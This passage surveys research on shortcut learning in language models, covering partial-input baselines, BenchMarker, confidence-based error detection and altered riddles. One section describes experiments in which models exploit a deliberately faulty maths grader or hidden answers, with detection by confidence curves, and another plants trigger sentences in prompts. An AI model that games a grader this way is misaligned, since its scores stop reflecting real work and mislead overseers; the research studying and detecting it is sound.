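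Private training data also make it hard to trace a suspected shortcut to its source. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studied spurious links between sentence structure and subject area, which can make a model do worse when a question on one subject has the structure typical of another. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on FlanV2, the dataset with the suspected links.

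A shortcut can also lead to an action. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent, a model that can search the web or run code, on factual questions and maths problems. Some of the factual questions contained a meaningless marker, "WEB_INDEX_742". When the same marker appeared in maths problems, the paper's measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on one test set and 19.9 on another. The researchers also put markers suggesting code into the maths problems, but these had almost no such effect on factual questions. During training the agent improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at maths, which may explain the difference. PMI or the z-test would still work on such data, but someone has to think of using an action, such as "searched", as the label.

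### What is left to count?

A few developers publish their pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the data behind OLMo 2, the predecessor of one of their test models, to check whether memorization explains why models still do well on MultiNLI when all the nouns are removed. They searched the data for 13-token sequences from the test examples and found text from 21% of MultiNLI's premises and 72% of those in the first round of ANLI, which draws on Wikipedia. Accuracy on the altered examples did not hold up any better when the premise was in the data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

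This kind of count shows whether a model may have seen a text, but not which words appear with which answers, because ordinary web pages have no labels. Sparse-autoencoder features can find patterns without labels, but this still requires the texts.

A partial-input test needs only the test examples and a prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis combined this test with their damaged inputs. They trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of MultiNLI's hypotheses, and it got 54.3% of the evaluation examples right. They called these examples easy and the rest hard. If a large model relies on the same clues as the classifier, its accuracy should drop less on easy examples than on hard ones when the damage leaves those clues in place.

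OLMo 3 32B behaved this way. It lost 7.5 points less on easy examples than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", it lost more on the easy examples. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. The commercially hosted models mostly did not, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy examples than on hard ones when the nouns were removed.

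Results were more uniform on the newly written examples. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and 14 volunteers labelled them without seeing the intended answer. The MultiNLI classifier got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style examples right but only 41.9% of those written to avoid its clues. The table shows the share of its above-chance performance that each model kept.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: clues avoided | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: clues avoided |
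|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

Without nouns, the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only four points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that most of these examples have a label from only one volunteer, that none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and that the hypotheses without clues are longer. The difference in length matters for the right half of the table because a longer hypothesis probably keeps more nouns and verbs. Keeping only nouns and verbs also deletes the adjectives, and on MultiNLI itself, OLMo 3 32B kept 38% of its performance in this condition but 55% when the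 adjectives stayed in. The reversal therefore can't be due to negation words alone.

Every model scored between 93% and 98% on the undamaged versions of the examples without clues, so the models can evidently do the task without the shortcut.

Another difficulty is that a model may give the same answer to almost every damaged input. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the MultiNLI examples and kept 22% of its above-chance performance, measured by raw accuracy. It kept 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by subtracting each answer's average score. The correction requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which some providers don't return.

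### Right answers without the question

Generative models can also beat random guessing on multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing among four options would give 25%.

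Some of this success does come from shortcuts. In one question, the options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

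But a model can also work out what the question probably was, or reject options that are false in themselves. One of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces by strategy and found these strategies more often than superficial ones. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. The model may have remembered some of these questions from training, though none of its guesses repeated one exactly. The traces may also not describe how the model chose its answer. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, but a justification invented afterwards would also pass this check.

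Knowledge can have the same effect as a shortcut, as it did in the SPR dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier found no useful clues in the wording of the questions, so the models probably knew the answers. Answering from knowledge is a flaw if the test is supposed to measure reading, but it isn't a spurious correlation.

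*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into an automatic check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. If the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, the program flags the item as having a shortcut. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 82% of the time on whether two questions matched.

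The second condition makes a big difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. It flagged 12% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 31% of HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

The rule can be wrong in both directions. A model that can rule out three options as false can choose the fourth without inferring the question, and BenchMarker would count that as a shortcut. If the model has memorized the whole item from training, its guessed question will match the original and the item will pass. BenchMarker covers memorization with a separate web search, which found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

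As with hypothesis-only baselines, a flag doesn't show that models use the shortcut when they see the full input. If they did, one might expect flagged items to be easier, but ten models averaged 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others, with benchmarks weighted equally. Removing the flagged items also left the models' ranking unchanged. The score comparison probably hides some of the effect, though, because the unflagged group includes items whose question the models could reconstruct, and these may be especially easy.

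### When the model is sure of a wrong answer

Researchers who can't trace a shortcut may still want to catch the errors it causes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) shows why a common approach, distrusting answers that the model seems unsure of, fails for errors that come from spurious correlations.

They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small GPT-2-style models on short texts describing half of these people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise its value was random. With 100 possible cities and ρ = 0.9, the city would match the surname for about 90% of people. The researchers then asked the models about people who were not in the training data. A model that has learned the correlation will confidently name the city that goes with the surname.

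As ρ increased, every detection method got worse at recognising such answers. The methods included measures of the model's uncertainty about its next words, a score based on attention, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors). Teaching the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ increased, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

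A simplified mathematical example shows why confidence measures fail. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and in one region of the input space it is +1 in 99% of cases. The best prediction there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Where the label is a coin toss, the best prediction is 0. A detector that rejects outputs close to zero will accept nearly everything in the correlated region, whether or not the model has seen the particular case, because high confidence is reasonable given the correlation. Wang, Dong and colleagues prove this for certain kernel methods, which approximate very wide neural networks. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check, but it would not generalise.

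The evidence from large models is weaker. For factual questions, Wang, Dong and colleagues measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. With more overlap, models were more confident and answered more consistently, and all the detectors did worse on two open models. But this overlap can reflect a genuine association, such as the one between Paris and France, as well as a spurious one.

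The study also shows that the methods available depend on access to the model. The researchers ran the probe, the attention score and the uncertainty measures only on the open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They used GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 through an online interface, so they could only ask each model how confident it was and compare ten answers to the same question. Head-based Token Attribution and other methods that follow a word through the network also need access to the model's internals.

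### Answers settled too early

Reasoning adds something to examine, because researchers can check when a model settles on its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, interrupt the model after each step of its reasoning and insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer. They then compute a confidence score from the probabilities p of all possible next tokens:

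C = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The score is 0 if one token is certain and about −2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely. Plotting it over the course of the reasoning gives a curve, and a large area under the curve means the model was confident early. Calculating this area doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues created known shortcuts by giving models of three to four billion parameters a way to succeed without solving the problem. Some prompts said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number. In other experiments, they hid the correct answer in the exercise number during training, or made the program that graded maths answers also accept any multiple of 5. They counted a response as a shortcut if it succeeded only with this help. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing shortcuts from genuine reasoning, as a range across three models.

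| Task | Hint in the prompt | Answer hidden in the exercise | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| maths | 0.78–0.83 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.95 |
| predicting what code does | 0.64–0.71 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |

Reading the model's reasoning was less informative than using the confidence curve. On maths, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.59 to 0.66 when it looked for shortcuts in the reasoning text, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the curve. The curve did worse on code than on maths, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to code's longer answers, which are harder to assess from one position.

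A model can settle on an answer early without using a shortcut, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can answer at once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that altered numbers affected the final answer 16 times as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. On easy tasks, then, the written steps may have little effect on the answer even when the model isn't using a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths problems, so their results don't show how many false alarms the method would raise on easy ones. They also set the threshold using examples they knew did or didn't involve a shortcut, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such examples.

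The method requires control over the model's reasoning and access to the next token's probabilities. A developer has both, but a customer of a hosted model often has neither. The method also doesn't indicate what the shortcut is.

### What can people still judge?

Annotators can't list the spurious words in a model's output if the model has no fixed set of labels, but they can still judge whether two questions ask the same thing, whether a short passage of reasoning uses a superficial trick, and whether a changed prompt has a clear answer. They agree fairly well on such tasks. A second researcher agreed with 93% of the strategy labels in a sample of 20 reasoning traces, and BenchMarker's annotators agreed on more than 80% of the items they both checked.

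Even simple prompts need this kind of checking. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 315 easy questions with several variants each and gave each original question to four people. They dropped 64 questions that fewer than three people solved. They then inspected the remaining 251 more closely and removed 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. Without these checks, many apparent model failures would have been caused by flaws in the test.

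Altered prompts can also replace the word lists that annotators labelled in earlier methods. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose concepts that might influence a decision, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. Its program reports a concept if the concept has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the model doesn't cite it as a reason. The program needs only the model's answers and written reasoning. In seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, it found known biases related to gender and race, and unexpected ones related to Spanish fluency and English proficiency. A person still has to decide which of these are spurious, because English proficiency may be a legitimate reason to hire a translator but not a warehouse worker.

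### Shortcuts in the prompt

Early tests of prompted models put the shortcut in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. They added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label, then added it to test texts with the other label. OPT-13B's accuracy on SST-2 film reviews fell from 96% to 62%. The trigger did little harm when it appeared only in the examples or only in the test texts, so the models must have learned the link between trigger and label from the prompt.

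Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts, partly because the smallest GPT-2 model lost almost no accuracy on average when the trigger was a single word. But this model's accuracy was about 50% to begin with, so it had hardly learned the task and had little to lose. The trend among the OPT models is more convincing, though not steady.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested shortcuts that models might have learned in training. They added a true but irrelevant negated statement, such as "and green is not red", to MultiNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It was 67.3% when the prompt included worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step.

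Negation explains only part of this drop. In another test, Yuan and colleagues added a phrase without a negation, such as "and red is red", repeated five times, and GPT-4 scored 67.4%. The two additions differ in length and position, so the comparison is imperfect, but strange text evidently confused the model even without a "not".

Newer models seem much less sensitive to irrelevant additions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked 20 factual questions neutrally and with two kinds of irrelevant framing, 20 times each. Every leading model took a single position on at least 17 of the questions, and half of the models did so on all 20. The questions were plain factual ones, so the result doesn't show that the same models would pass the older NLI tests.

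Large models do worse on familiar questions when one detail is changed. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday, and the answer is that his horse is called Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Friday to Monday, which removes the puzzle because Monday is three days after Friday. On 30 such pairs, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

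Memorization seems to be a large part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better the models reproduced the rest of a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the more often they got the altered version wrong. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them detect the change, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detected it anyway.

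Other altered puzzles give similar results. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), disguising famous probability puzzles lowered the models' accuracy by more than 20% on average. One of these puzzles was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant may switch doors after the host opens one. Several models still recommended switching in a variant where staying is correct. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) changed the example sentences in puzzles from a linguistics olympiad and found that models gave answers that contradicted the new examples. The models may have remembered the published solutions or relied on patterns from widely spoken languages, and the paper doesn't determine which.

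Extended reasoning doesn't remove every inconsistency. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, the average score was 85.8%. If each attempt independently had a 97% chance of success, only 61% of these sets of 16 attempts would be free of errors. So the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions, as one would expect if something in them misleads the model. But the cause need not be a spurious correlation. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture.
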